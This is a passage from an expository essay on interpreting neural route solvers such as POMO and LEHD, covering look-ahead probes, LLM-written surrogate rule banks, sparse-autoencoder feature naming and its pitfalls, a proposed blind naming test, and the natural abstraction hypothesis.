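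People and all three solvers respond to nearness, but this is expected, because a tour's length is a sum of distances and any method that produces short tours has to favour short links. Some form of look-ahead is also useful to anyone who builds a tour one step at a time, because the best next step depends on what comes after it. Askari and colleagues took their method from studies of networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In Sokoban, probes could recover a network's actions roughly 50 steps ahead. If look-ahead appears in such different tasks, finding it in both people and LEHD would reveal more about sequential decisions in general than about how either represents a tour.

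AM and POMO also build tours step by step but show little sign of looking ahead in this way, so the task alone doesn't make every network do it. LEHD may look ahead because of its heavy decoder or because it was trained on optimal tours. Each correct answer in that training depended on all the points not yet visited, so LEHD may have learned to look ahead by imitating an optimal solver, whereas people have no comparable training.

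Zhang and colleagues also probed a version of POMO trained on solved tours. On 20-point problems, its linear scores were almost the same as those of the ordinary POMO, at 0.21 against 0.20 for distance and 0.76 for both on optimal links. Training on optimal tours was therefore not enough to give POMO embeddings like LEHD's, which suggests that LEHD's heavy decoder accounts for the difference, at least for these two properties.

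Nobody has reported running the look-ahead probes on the version of POMO trained on solved tours. Askari and colleagues kept each network's original training method, arguing that switching it would need a substantial redesign. Since this version already exists, running their probes on it would take little work and could separate the two explanations. If it also showed no look-ahead, the heavy decoder would be the more likely cause.

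The experiment with moved points could also be run on people, since it needs no access to internal states. The experimenter would show people a half-finished tour with two plausible next dots, and in some versions would shorten the route beyond one of them without changing the distance to either. If people chose that dot more often in those versions, they would be taking later dots into account. Shortening the route only from the third dot onwards, then only from the fourth, would show how far ahead they look. LEHD could solve the same half-finished tours, which would give the first direct comparison of how far ahead people and LEHD look.

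## Solver decisions rewritten as named rules

Another way to study a solver is to build a second one that makes the same choices using rules people can read. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for POMO and LEHD in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*. Their second solver, which they call a surrogate, consists of short programs with names such as "hull-sweep early" and "isolated rescue", plus a neural network that weights the programs at each step. Some of the names resemble concepts psychologists have proposed for people. But a surrogate can match a solver's choices without working the way the solver does.

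### A bank of programs and a router

The method has five steps:

1. Run the solver on random problems and record the probability it gives to each unvisited point at each step.
2. Have a language model propose strategies in plain words and write each one as a program that scores the unvisited points. Convert the scores to probabilities.
3. Train a neural network, the router, to weight the programs at each step so that their weighted average comes close to the solver's probabilities.
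4. From time to time, show the language model some steps where a program chose wrongly. It writes a diagnosis and revises the code. If no revision of the code helps, it revises the strategy and writes the program again.
5. When training stalls, add programs for the steps that every program gets wrong, and drop programs that contribute little.

The surrogate's probability of going to point a in situation s is

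$$\pi_S(a \mid s) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(s)\,V_m(a \mid s),$$

where M is the number of programs, V<sub>m</sub> is the probability from program m and w<sub>m</sub> is the router's weight for that program. In the five-point example, suppose the tour is at A and the choice is between E, which is near, and B, which is far from the middle. One program favours near points and gives E 0.9 and B 0.1. Another favours points far from the middle and gives the reverse. If the router's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, E gets 0.34 and B gets 0.66, so the surrogate goes to B. With the weights swapped, it would go to E. The programs are the same in both cases, so the explanation of the choice lies partly in the router.

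The same formula determines which program to revise. A program's share of an error is its weight multiplied by the error of the whole mixture, so the language model mostly revises programs that had a large weight when the surrogate was wrong.

To add programs, the language model sorts the unexplained steps into what appear to be types of failure and writes a candidate program for each. The procedure refines the candidates, then adds them one at a time, most useful first, until the next would add too little. To drop programs, the procedure temporarily removes each one in turn and measures how much worse the surrogate does on separate validation problems. It then deletes the program whose removal does the least harm, if that harm is small enough, and repeats.

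For 100-point problems, the result was 14 programs for POMO and 11 for LEHD. The LEHD run took 5,471 language model calls. The prompts included an instruction not to propose strategies that worked the same way as existing ones, so some of the variety in the bank comes from that instruction and not from the solver.

### Why the last few steps matter most

The surrogates make the same choice as the original solver at about 94 to 95 per cent of steps on the TSP. Much of that agreement is easy to reach, because going to the nearest unvisited point already matches about 83 per cent of the choices in good tours. In one POMO tour that Duan and colleagues examine, only 16 of the 99 steps went to a point other than the nearest unvisited one.

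The few steps where POMO skips the nearest point make most of the difference in tour length, because the nearest-neighbour rule by itself produces far longer tours. A bank of rules has to explain those steps, since the nearest-neighbour rule already covers nearly all the others.

The overall figures put a lower limit on how often the surrogates match the solver when it doesn't go to the nearest point. Suppose 17 per cent of the solver's steps are of this kind. If all of a surrogate's mistakes were among them, it would match 65 to 71 per cent of these steps. If some of its mistakes were at other steps, it would match more. Either way, it does much better than the nearest-neighbour rule, which matches none of them.

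An error rate of 5 or 6 per cent means that five or six choices in a 100-point tour differ from the solver's, and each can change the rest of the tour. When the surrogate and the solver each built a whole greedy tour, the two tours shared 79 per cent of their links for POMO and 80 per cent for LEHD. The surrogate's tours were 3.8 per cent longer than POMO's and 2.6 per cent longer than LEHD's. With search, which keeps the best of many attempts, the differences in length fell to 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. But search hides individual mistakes, so these smaller differences are weaker evidence about whether the rules are right.

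### What the named rules compute

Duan and colleagues illustrate POMO's bank with three rules. They describe these rules differently when discussing the example tour than when summarizing the code.

| Name | Description with the example tour | What the code computes |
|---|---|---|
| Hull-sweep early | Visits hull points near the start of the tour | Early on, favours points far from the centroid; later, mostly nearness |
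| Isolated rescue | Picks up points in sparse areas before they require a detour | Favours near points whose second-nearest neighbour is much farther away than their nearest |
| Far-from-start first | Visits points far from the start and leaves nearer ones for the end | Mostly nearness, with a bonus for distance from the start that grows late in the tour |

The "hull" rule uses normalised distance from the centroid, which is the average position of the points, instead of computing a hull. In the five-point example this makes no difference, because the four corners are all about 5 cm from the centroid and E is about 1 cm away. But in a square with sides of length 1, a point at the middle of one side is on the hull and only 0.5 from the centre. The rule would favour a point 0.1 from each of two adjacent sides, which is 0.57 from the centre, even though with 100 points it will usually be interior.

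The mismatch is worse for "isolated rescue", which mostly favours points with one close neighbour. Suppose two points are 1 cm apart and all others are at least 10 cm away. For each of the two, the second-nearest neighbour is at least 9 cm farther away than the nearest, so the rule favours them strongly. An isolated point whose two nearest neighbours are both 10 cm away gets no bonus. For the last eight points, the rule switches to estimating the length of the next six steps.

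Another program in the bank does measure isolation. It gives candidate i the score

$$-d_{ci} + (1.5 + 2p)\,\min_j d_{ij},$$

where c is the current point, p is the tour's progress from 0 to 1, and j ranges over the other unvisited points. Suppose one candidate is 0.05 away and has a neighbour at 0.04, while another is 0.10 away and has its nearest neighbour at 0.065. The program prefers the nearer candidate for the first quarter of the tour and the more isolated one after that.

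One of LEHD's programs looks two steps ahead. It adds the distance to a candidate, the distance from there to the best following point, and a fraction of the distance from that point back to the start. That fraction grows as fewer points remain. This is at least consistent with the evidence that LEHD takes later points and its destination into account.

POMO's bank also seems to lack a rule for turning direction. POMO usually goes round a layout clockwise, but none of the 14 descriptions mentions a direction. Distances, and angles measured without regard to left or right, are the same in a mirror image, so rules built from them can't favour clockwise over anticlockwise. Measuring the average angle of the surrogate's tours would show whether they also tend to run clockwise. If they do, the tendency probably comes from the router.

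### Moving points to test the rules

Duan and colleagues also tested whether the solvers respond to the properties that the programs compute. They changed a problem so that a target point had less of some property, and compared this with a control change designed to leave other things the same. They measured the effect on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to a reference point's. They ran the tests on both the original solvers and the surrogates.

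For the hull property, POMO's log-odds differed by 9.57 on average, a factor of about 14,000 in the odds. In a choice between only two points, that difference could lower the target's probability from 99 per cent to less than 1 per cent. POMO responds very strongly to something that changes in this test. But the program computes the hull property as distance from the centroid, so the result doesn't show that POMO responds to the hull itself. An experimenter could separate the two by adding a point just outside the target, which would take the target off the hull but hardly change its distance from the centroid.

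To test isolation, the experimenters moved the target towards a neighbour or, as a control, the same distance away from it, without changing the target's distance from the current point. LEHD's log-odds differed by 1.47 between the two moves, a factor of about four in the odds, and the effect was in the expected direction in 76 per cent of cases. LEHD responded more strongly to isolation than its own surrogate, whose log-odds differed by only 0.54.

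In the look-ahead experiment by Askari and colleagues, LEHD might simply have favoured a crowded area. The isolation test makes that explanation less plausible, because LEHD became less likely to choose a point that had moved towards a neighbour. However, the two studies may have tested different kinds of situation.

In a test on vehicle routing, a rule described the surrogate better than it described the solver, POMO. The rule, one program in a bank for POMO, favours customers surrounded by a lot of unmet demand. Moving demand away from the area around a customer changed the surrogate's log-odds in the expected direction in 97 per cent of cases and changed its top choice in 43 per cent. It changed POMO's log-odds in the expected direction in only 56 per cent of cases and its top choice in 10 per cent. Testing only the surrogate would therefore have greatly overestimated how consistently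 POMO responds to nearby demand.

### Removing programs and shortening them

In another test, Duan and colleagues removed whichever program had the largest weight and rescaled the other weights. This changed the surrogate's next choice 94 per cent of the time for POMO's bank and 98 per cent for LEHD's. Removing one of the other programs at random in the same situations changed the choice less than 1 per cent of the time.

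The programs with the largest weights therefore determine what the surrogate does. Removing one changes the choice surprisingly often, given that all 14 of POMO's programs favour nearby points and we might expect the others to agree with it. Perhaps a program with little weight at some step is a poor guide there because revision has fitted it to other situations. The test doesn't show whether POMO has a part that corresponds to the program, because it removes the program only from the surrogate.

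The programs can also be much simpler. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on 100-point problems with limits on the code. In the strictest version, each program could use at most two of these quantities: distance to the current point, distance to the start, distance to the nearest neighbour, local density, change of heading, distance from the centroid and the number of unvisited points. POMO's programs could also use the tour's progress. The table shows how much longer the surrogate's tours were than the solver's, with search.

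| | Programs | Statements of code | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, no limits | 16 | 537 | 0.03% |
| POMO, medium limits | 29 | 154 | 0.46% |
| POMO, strict limits | 8 | 51 | 0.58% |
| LEHD, no limits | 10 | 419 | 0.17% |
| LEHD, medium limits | 28 | 206 | 0.26% |
| LEHD, strict limits | 10 | 49 | 0.33% |

Cutting POMO's bank from 537 statements to 51 worsened its result by about half a percentage point. One of the short programs multiplies distance by −6 and adds 1.5 times a measure of how close the next step is to straight ahead. The hull isn't among the quantities the programs can use, and they can't use the loops or sorting normally needed to compute it. A surrogate can therefore come close to POMO's tour lengths even though none of its programs computes the hull.

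The router, however, is a neural network that receives the layout and might compute the hull itself. It also isn't much simpler than the solver. For POMO on 100-point problems, the router has four layers like those in POMO's encoder, which has six. In a test with the programs held fixed, greedy tours were 16.3 per cent longer than POMO's with a one-layer router and 10.0 per cent longer with a two-layer router.

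Programs without a router did much worse. Two coding agents, based on GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, each wrote a single program of about the same total length as the strictly limited banks. The better program was 3.9 per cent worse than POMO and 1.6 per cent worse than LEHD, compared with 0.58 and 0.33 per cent for the banks. The router, which people cannot read, seems to account for much of the surrogate's success by choosing when to apply each rule.

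### Several banks, equally good

If the rules in a bank are the solver's concepts, repeating the procedure should produce the same rules. Duan and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds and got similar scores, but they did not compare the rules. They also found the method works about equally well with different language models. The banks for POMO at 50 and 100 points contain nearly identical rules, but the rules appear in the same order and in almost the same words, so they are presumably versions of one bank rather than independent results.

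The limited banks already show that very different sets of rules can do almost equally well. The strictly limited bank couldn't include "Hull-sweep early", because that rule has four stages and combines several quantities, but the bank's tours are still within 0.6 per cent of POMO's in length. Banks that produce equally long tours could differ in how often they match POMO's choices, so a better test would be to compare several banks that match those choices equally often.

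Statisticians call this problem the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's 2001 term for different models fitting the same data about equally well. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines the set of such models as every model trained on the same data whose average error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) show that the effect remains even when the tolerance is zero. They trained several networks to imitate the same expert, each from different random starting values. They then checked every situation the networks could reach and confirmed that some of the networks behaved identically, though these still differed in which inputs affected their output most. Identical behaviour therefore doesn't establish what a network relies on, and neither does 95 per cent agreement.

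Copying a model adds another source of variation, because the copy depends on which examples it learns from. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that when a decision tree imitates a more complicated model, the resulting explanation may reflect the sample more than the model. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) proposes enlarging the sample until repeated attempts select the same copy. That is harder with free-form programs, because programs that look different can make the same choices. But an experimenter could run every program from several banks on the same situations and match those that choose the same points.

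The router makes the problem worse. With a perfect router, a bank that contained only the rules "go to the nearest point", "go to the second nearest" and so on would reproduce any solver exactly, because every possible choice has some rank by distance. The rules would then explain almost nothing, and all the knowledge of routes would be in the router. A real router is far from perfect, so this bank would make a useful control. The contribution of the named rules would be the extra agreement they achieve over this bank with the same router.

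A similar objection applies to the contrast Duan and colleagues draw between the two solvers. They describe POMO's surrogate as planning by phase, since many of its rules change as the tour proceeds, and LEHD's as relying on local geometry. But only POMO's programs receive the tour's progress as an input. The experimenters also told the language model to avoid thresholds tied to a particular problem size when writing LEHD's programs. Some of the difference between the two sets of programs could therefore come from how the task was set up.

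So no single bank can count as the list of POMO's concepts. A rule that recurred across independent banks would be a better candidate for one of those concepts, especially if different language models wrote the banks, though the models may describe things in similar ways. The tests on the original solvers are more reliable because LEHD's response to isolation doesn't depend on which bank suggested the test.

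### Behaviour and mechanism

A correct account of POMO should also reproduce its failures. At 500 points, the surrogate's greedy tours are 15 per cent shorter than POMO's, so its rules leave out whatever goes wrong in POMO on large problems. LEHD's surrogate is closer to the original, with tours 4.8 per cent longer than LEHD's at that size.

Readable rules can still help repair the surrogate. On 100-point layouts in a thin diagonal band, a good tour goes out along one side and back along the other. The surrogate for POMO visited both sides on the way out and had to make a long trip back, so its greedy tours were 24 per cent too long. Duan and colleagues saw that none of the 14 programs saved points for the return, and added rules that did. This reduced the gap to 7 per cent without changing the router. Adding the same rule to POMO's own scores gave worse results than the edited surrogate,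 so a change that repairs the surrogate does not necessarily repair the solver.

Duan and colleagues say their explanations "do not establish the teacher's internal reasoning", where the teacher is the original solver. Moving points shows that a change in the layout causes a change in the solver's choice, but not how the solver gets from one to the other. On the four levels, this is strong evidence about behaviour but no direct evidence of an internal feature.

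POMO's design shows how much a program can differ from the network's own computation. The isolation program finds each candidate's nearest unvisited neighbour afresh at every step. POMO can at best approximate the result, because its embeddings are fixed and it uses a single query at each step. Distance from the centroid suits POMO better, because the decoder can average the positions of the unvisited points to form its query, and the squared distance from that average is a sum of products of the kind the decoder computes. LEHD's heavy decoder could measure isolation much as the program does. Only probes and interventions on the networks' embeddings could show whether either network actually computes these quantities.

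## Whether the names come from the analyst

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns features as lists of numbers, and someone then has to decide to call one of them "boundary". If analysts bring such words with them, the overlap between the words for people and the words for networks may only tell us about analysts. We can set out this suspicion, the artefact argument, in three steps:

1. Analysts take their vocabulary from human route planning.
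2. Their methods would produce features that fit this vocabulary even in systems that don't use the concepts.
3. So finding such features is no evidence that a solver shares concepts with people.

The conclusion is only that this kind of finding can't show whether solvers have human concepts. It depends mostly on the second premise, because a method that would report a boundary feature in any network gives no information about this network. The first premise explains why the names would then match the ones psychologists use.

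### Where the words come from

The first premise is only roughly true. Narad and colleagues describe their boundary, cluster and separator features as "echoing classic human and heuristic intuitions", but none of the 25 works they cite is a psychological study of tours made by people. They take their vocabulary from geometry and operations research.

The psychologists and the analysts of neural solvers drew on the same technical vocabulary. The convex hull comes from geometry, the nearest-neighbour rule and the insertion cost come from operations research, and Kong and Schunn built their model on a standard clustering algorithm. The two groups could therefore use the same terms without either copying the other.

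Experimenters named the human strategies too, so those names may also come from the analyst. Marupudi and colleagues had students circle clusters before drawing any tours, which gave them the concept of a cluster along with the task. Unlike networks, people can describe what they did in their own words. Tenbrink and Wiener collected such descriptions but still had to match them to strategies.

However, analysts also notice things for which they have no ready-made human word. Separators have no clear counterpart in the accounts of human tours, and the web page for the 2025 study lists some features as "Unclear / Mysterious". Askari and colleagues found a fixed turning direction in POMO, whereas the hull model of human tours picks its direction at random.

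### What turns up in random networks

The route solver's SAE has 1,024 features, enough to make accidental matches likely. If each independently had a 0.3 per cent chance of looking like a boundary feature by accident, there would be a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding a boundary feature therefore means little unless we know how many to expect from an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model then described 100 features from each SAE, based on passages in which each feature was active. It used each description to predict whether highlighted words in other passages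 activated the feature.

In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, but in the smallest model they scored noticeably worse. A control that replaced every input word with fresh noise scored close to chance, so the test could detect features with no pattern.

The descriptions did differ in kind. In an untrained copy, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers", while a middle-layer feature in the trained model responded to various phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, but features of the random copies stayed tied to one or a few words. A word has the same initial embedding wherever it occurs, and random layers can pass that regularity on to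 the SAE.

The inputs to a route solver repeat places in the square, much as text repeats words. Two points at the same place in different layouts start with the same embedding, so an SAE on a random solver could well find features for edges, spots and half-planes. The spread over words would correspond to how much a feature's value varies among points at the same place. A feature tied to one place would have no such variation, just as a feature tied to one word has no spread over words.

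The result also may not apply to routes. A solver the size of Narad and colleagues' has about three million parameters, far fewer than the smallest Pythia model, and the random copies were least convincing in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and others, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful concepts in board games needn't be rare in the way particular words are, and the same may be true of hull points.

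In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but added randomness to the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. This SAE scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary one. It also did about as well as the ordinary one (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of editing facts, such as changing the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for the language Parisians speak.

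The 37-degree limit weakens this criticism because it leaves room for learning. A direction at that limit has 36 per cent of its squared length outside the random direction. With directions fixed completely at random, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs find nothing. Still, a readable description and a successful edit are weaker evidence than they seem if a largely random set of features can achieve them.

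A second experiment bears on the route solver's SAE, which reconstructs the embeddings almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data by adding together a few known features out of 3,200, then checked whether SAEs recovered them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, top-k, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. This is somewhat reassuring because the route solver's SAE is also top-k, but the artificial features occurred independently, whereas being near the edge and being on the hull tend to occur together.

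There is one random-weight baseline for route solvers, in an earlier version of the study that became *Beyond Solving* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2026), and it uses linear probes, not an SAE. As already described, a probe's first choice of which point to remove was right much more often with trained weights than with random ones. The difference is clearer in the probe's full ranking of the points, whose correlation with the true ranking was 0.41 with trained weights and 0.00 with random ones, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

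A more powerful probe showed a smaller difference, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.60. Linear probes can distinguish a trained solver from a random one, so not every method finds the same things in both. But this comparison has not been made for the boundary, cluster and separator features.

### Features that change from run to run

An SAE's training starts from random numbers, set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42 per cent of features were shared for SAEs of about 32,000 features on a small Pythia model, and 30 per cent for SAEs of 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

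The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of one SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for accuracy, but its counterpart in another run pointed in an almost unrelated direction. An analyst can therefore accurately name a feature that another analyst, training an SAE on the same network with a different seed, would not find.

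Top-k SAEs depended more on the random seed than an older type did. Features learned from different seeds also overlapped less as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or the number active at once. The route solver's SAE should be more stable because it has few features, but less stable because it allows about a tenth of them to be active at every point.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75 per cent. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never, and the first group was larger.

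Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. Another language model, GPT-5, could tell from a description alone whether a feature was stable 88 per cent of the time, so the descriptions aren't arbitrary interpretations of noise.

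The unstable features didn't recur individually across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the embedding space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often divide the same region differently.

Narad and colleagues report that the same types of feature appeared in several training runs. Suppose two SAEs divide the square into patches with different centres. Few individual features would match, but an analyst would find "spots" in both. Agreement on types therefore shows that the names don't depend on one seed, but it can't show that they describe something the solver learned about routes, because every run used points from the same square.

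An analyst can avoid depending on the SAE's random seed by studying a network's own neurons or the separate numbers in its embeddings, but the examples used to interpret them can still mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share one simple meaning, but sentences from another collection of text suggested a different meaning for that neuron. The plots of the route solver's features have the same weakness, since they show only evenly scattered layouts.

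These results support the second premise for names that an analyst gives after looking at examples, but much less where the experimenter defines the property in advance and the method can give a negative result. Zhang and colleagues' linear probe, for instance, could recover the distance from the current point to an unvisited one in LEHD, but could barely recover the distance between two unvisited points. The artefact argument applies even less to the look-ahead probes, because they predict the solver's own later choices, which can be identified without interpreting a picture.

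### What the names leave out

An incomplete set of names can also mislead. Narad and colleagues (2026) offer a way to see what else the embeddings contain, because they examine what the embeddings are useful for without naming the features.

Geometric rules that take little compute can also be used to choose the point to remove or the line to keep. For a point i between neighbours j and k in the shortest tour, the splice rule removes i and joins j to k. The estimated saving equals the insertion cost from the first section. In the five-point example, splicing out corner A saves 4.0 cm, but finding the new shortest tour without A saves 5.0 cm, because it is then shorter to visit E between D and B. The rule doesn't account for such rearrangements, which an embedding might help to predict.

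For a line between u and v, the detour rule finds the third point w that would add the least length if placed between them. This added length is the insertion cost used earlier. A stronger rule, called 2-opt repair, removes the line and one other line of the tour, then reconnects the pieces in the way that adds the least length. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each method's first choice was right, then the percentage in which the right answer was among its first five.

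| | Point to remove | Line to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule (distance to nearest neighbour; detour) | 44.0 / 85.7 | 54.0 / 94.0 |
| Rule applied to the shortest tour (splice; 2-opt repair) | 63.0 / 79.0 | 67.0 / 96.5 |
| Network trained on geometry only | 57.7 / 87.3 | 14.0 / 49.0 |
| Transformer probe on the solver's embeddings | 61.5 / 90.2 | 46.2 / 81.8 |
| Probe combined with a geometric method | 65.3 / 93.3 | 73.0 / 98.0 |

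The probe is combined with the geometry-only network to identify the point to remove, and with 2-opt repair to identify the line to keep. Each combination did better than either of its parts, which suggests that the embeddings contain something the geometric methods miss. But the margins are small, and an improvement from 67 to 73 per cent is only six of the 100 test problems. The same type of probe scored 51 per cent on the line to keep in one run but averaged 46 per cent over five, so differences of this size can come from chance.

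The detour rule is better than the transformer probe at identifying which line to keep, although it is just a formula with three distances. It calculates insertion cost, which the hull and pyramid models of human tours also use to place each point. Insertion cost is therefore a good candidate for a concept that people and solvers share, but none of the solver's features has been named for it. An experimenter could test for it by training a linear probe to predict how much each point adds to the length of the shortest tour, using a network with random weights as a control.

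We don't know how much of the probe's success comes from the boundary, cluster and separator features, because the study used whole embeddings. Giving a probe only those features would show how much accuracy remains. If accuracy fell to the level of a random solver, the named features would not capture what training added. Some important content is already known to lack a name, such as the two numbers in LEHD's final embeddings that its tours depend on.

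Figures from the two versions of the study aren't comparable, because the problems changed. The earlier version used evenly scattered points and straight-line distances. *Beyond Solving* mainly tests on real road networks in 80 cities, where the trip between two points can be longer one way than the other, and it uses a different solver designed for these problems. Its training answers come from a strong approximate program instead of Concorde. It also adds the task of choosing five points to remove together. There are too many sets of five to check them all, so Narad and colleagues used trial and error to train a small network for this task.

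Methods that used the solver's internal states did best on most of these tasks and beat simple repair rules on several measures. On roads, a shortest tour isn't guaranteed to visit hull points in order, because the proof assumes that a straight line is shorter than a detour, and one-way streets break that assumption. A solver for road problems can therefore have useful embeddings that terms from plane geometry, such as "hull", describe badly.

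### What a name has to do

Defenders of the names can reply that it doesn't matter where a word came from. "Hull" is a correct name for a feature that follows the hull, even if the analyst thought of it only because a psychologist had used it. On this view, a name is justified if it predicts the feature's values on new layouts, remains accurate under interventions and does better than rival names.

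I think this is the right reply — *a name is a hypothesis*.

 

The layout fully determines the encoder's embeddings and therefore each feature's value, so a complete account of a feature would predict all of its variation. Suppose a point's position in the square predicted 80 per cent of the variation in a boundary feature, and position and hull membership together predicted 95 per cent. Hull membership would then account for 15 of the 20 percentage points that position leaves unexplained, and five would remain unexplained. If adding hull membership did not improve the prediction, the analyst would not be justified in naming the feature after the hull.

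Interventions need similar care. In the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, the experimenter trains a selector to find which features to change. With tens of thousands to choose from, even largely random features can combine to produce the right edit. In a fairer test, the experimenter chooses the feature and predicts the effect beforehand, as in the proposed test that copies a hull point's value into an interior point.

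The comparison with rival names is the hardest of the three to complete, because it covers only the names someone has thought of. If they all come from the same textbooks, the winner may only be the best of a poor set. That is a reason to let people who don't know the textbooks propose names too.

### A blind naming test

A blind test would measure how much of the naming comes from the namer. It needs features from several sources, all shown in the same format:

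- the SAE of the trained route solver
- the same type of SAE on a solver with random weights
- the same type of SAE on a network with the same design that learned to visit points from left to right, a task that needs neither hulls nor clusters
- artificial features that the experimenter computes from a formula, such as hull membership, distance from the edge of the square or the number of close neighbours

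A random network alone is a weak comparison, because any training might make the embeddings more orderly. The left-to-right network shows what training on the same square does without route planning. The artificial features test whether namers can recognise a hull when there is one. If they call a feature for the edge of the square "hull" half the time, their use of the word for the solver's features is little evidence that those features represent the hull.

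Each namer sees one layout at a time, with the points coloured by the feature's value, and writes a free-text description. Namers don't know which source a feature came from. Half are route researchers, and the other half have never heard of the problem and know only that the pictures show dots. If only the researchers write "hull" and "cluster", that supports the first premise of the artefact argument.

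Other people then use the descriptions, without the pictures, to predict the feature's values in new layouts, some of which should be clustered or shrunken. They also compare pairs of points that occupy nearly the same position in two different layouts, and judge which of the two activates the feature. A description that refers only to position can't distinguish these points, so it should score about 50 per cent. A correct description of a hull or cluster feature should score well above that.

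If the artefact argument is right, names from human route planning should be as common and as accurate for the control networks as for the route solver. If it is wrong, they should be more common for the route solver and predict its features better, especially in the matched pairs. The test needs many features. Even with 100 from each source, if 20 had boundary names for the solver and 10 for a control, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. Features from one network aren't independent, so the experimenter should use several networks of each kind.

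The same procedure works for people. Namers would see finished tours, some drawn by people and others produced by Concorde or by a method that repairs crossings in a random tour, and would describe how each one was planned. If they wrote "went round the outside" or "finished one group at a time" as often for Concorde's tours as for people's, those descriptions would reflect what short tours look like, not how people draw them. Recording the order in which people drew their lines would strengthen the test, since a finished tour doesn't show whether someone started in the middle or joined separate pieces.

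## Convergence and the natural abstraction hypothesis

A blind naming test could show that people and a solver share a concept, but not why they share it. One possible explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different learners end up with the same ones.

### What the hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He split it into three claims:

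- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a small summary contains everything about the system that matters far away.
- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence.* A wide variety of learning systems learn and use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth's example of the first claim is a box of bouncing balls. Tiny uncertainties about the balls' positions grow with every collision until the positions become unpredictable. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these quantities are useful for later predictions.

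The claims can fail separately. There might be good summaries of the world that people don't use. People and networks might also share concepts for a reason unrelated to the world's structure, for instance because a language model learned its concepts from human writing. Route solvers help avoid that problem because they are trained without human writing or tours drawn by people.

In a weaker version of convergence, learners all draw on one small stock of concepts but may use different parts of it. In a stronger version, those concepts are also separate, with no continuous range of blends between them. For example, someone studying a spinning gear could track its speed and its temperature, or only their product, which is a blend of the two. If many such blends worked equally well, two learners could each have a good concept and still not share it.

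Alignment researchers care about this hypothesis because people value things like trees, cars and other people, not arrangements of particles. If an AI system forms the same concepts without help, its designers can look for them inside it and refer to them in its goals. Otherwise, they first have to translate between its concepts and ours. Wentworth calls the hypothesis an empirical claim and suggests that one way to test it is to train networks in simulated environments whose abstractions are known. Studying a route solver comes close to this test, since researchers can compute the convex hull of its points exactly.

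### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the hypothesis into theorems. A latent is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains how observations are related. Divide the observations into two parts, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

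The first condition, independence, is that once we know Λ, we can learn nothing more about either part from the other. The second, recovery, is that we can work out Λ from either part alone. H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. In a gas at a steady temperature, we can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one portion from those of another. Temperature is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

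The main theorem is that any latent that meets the independence condition determines any latent that meets the recovery condition. Intuitively, anything we can recover from either part alone is information the parts share, and a latent that makes the parts independent must contain all the information they share. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both parts, and each uses their own latent to explain how the parts are connected. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

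No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent, since either trivially makes the two parts independent. Alice can therefore be sure that her latent is a function of his only if she could recover hers from either part alone.

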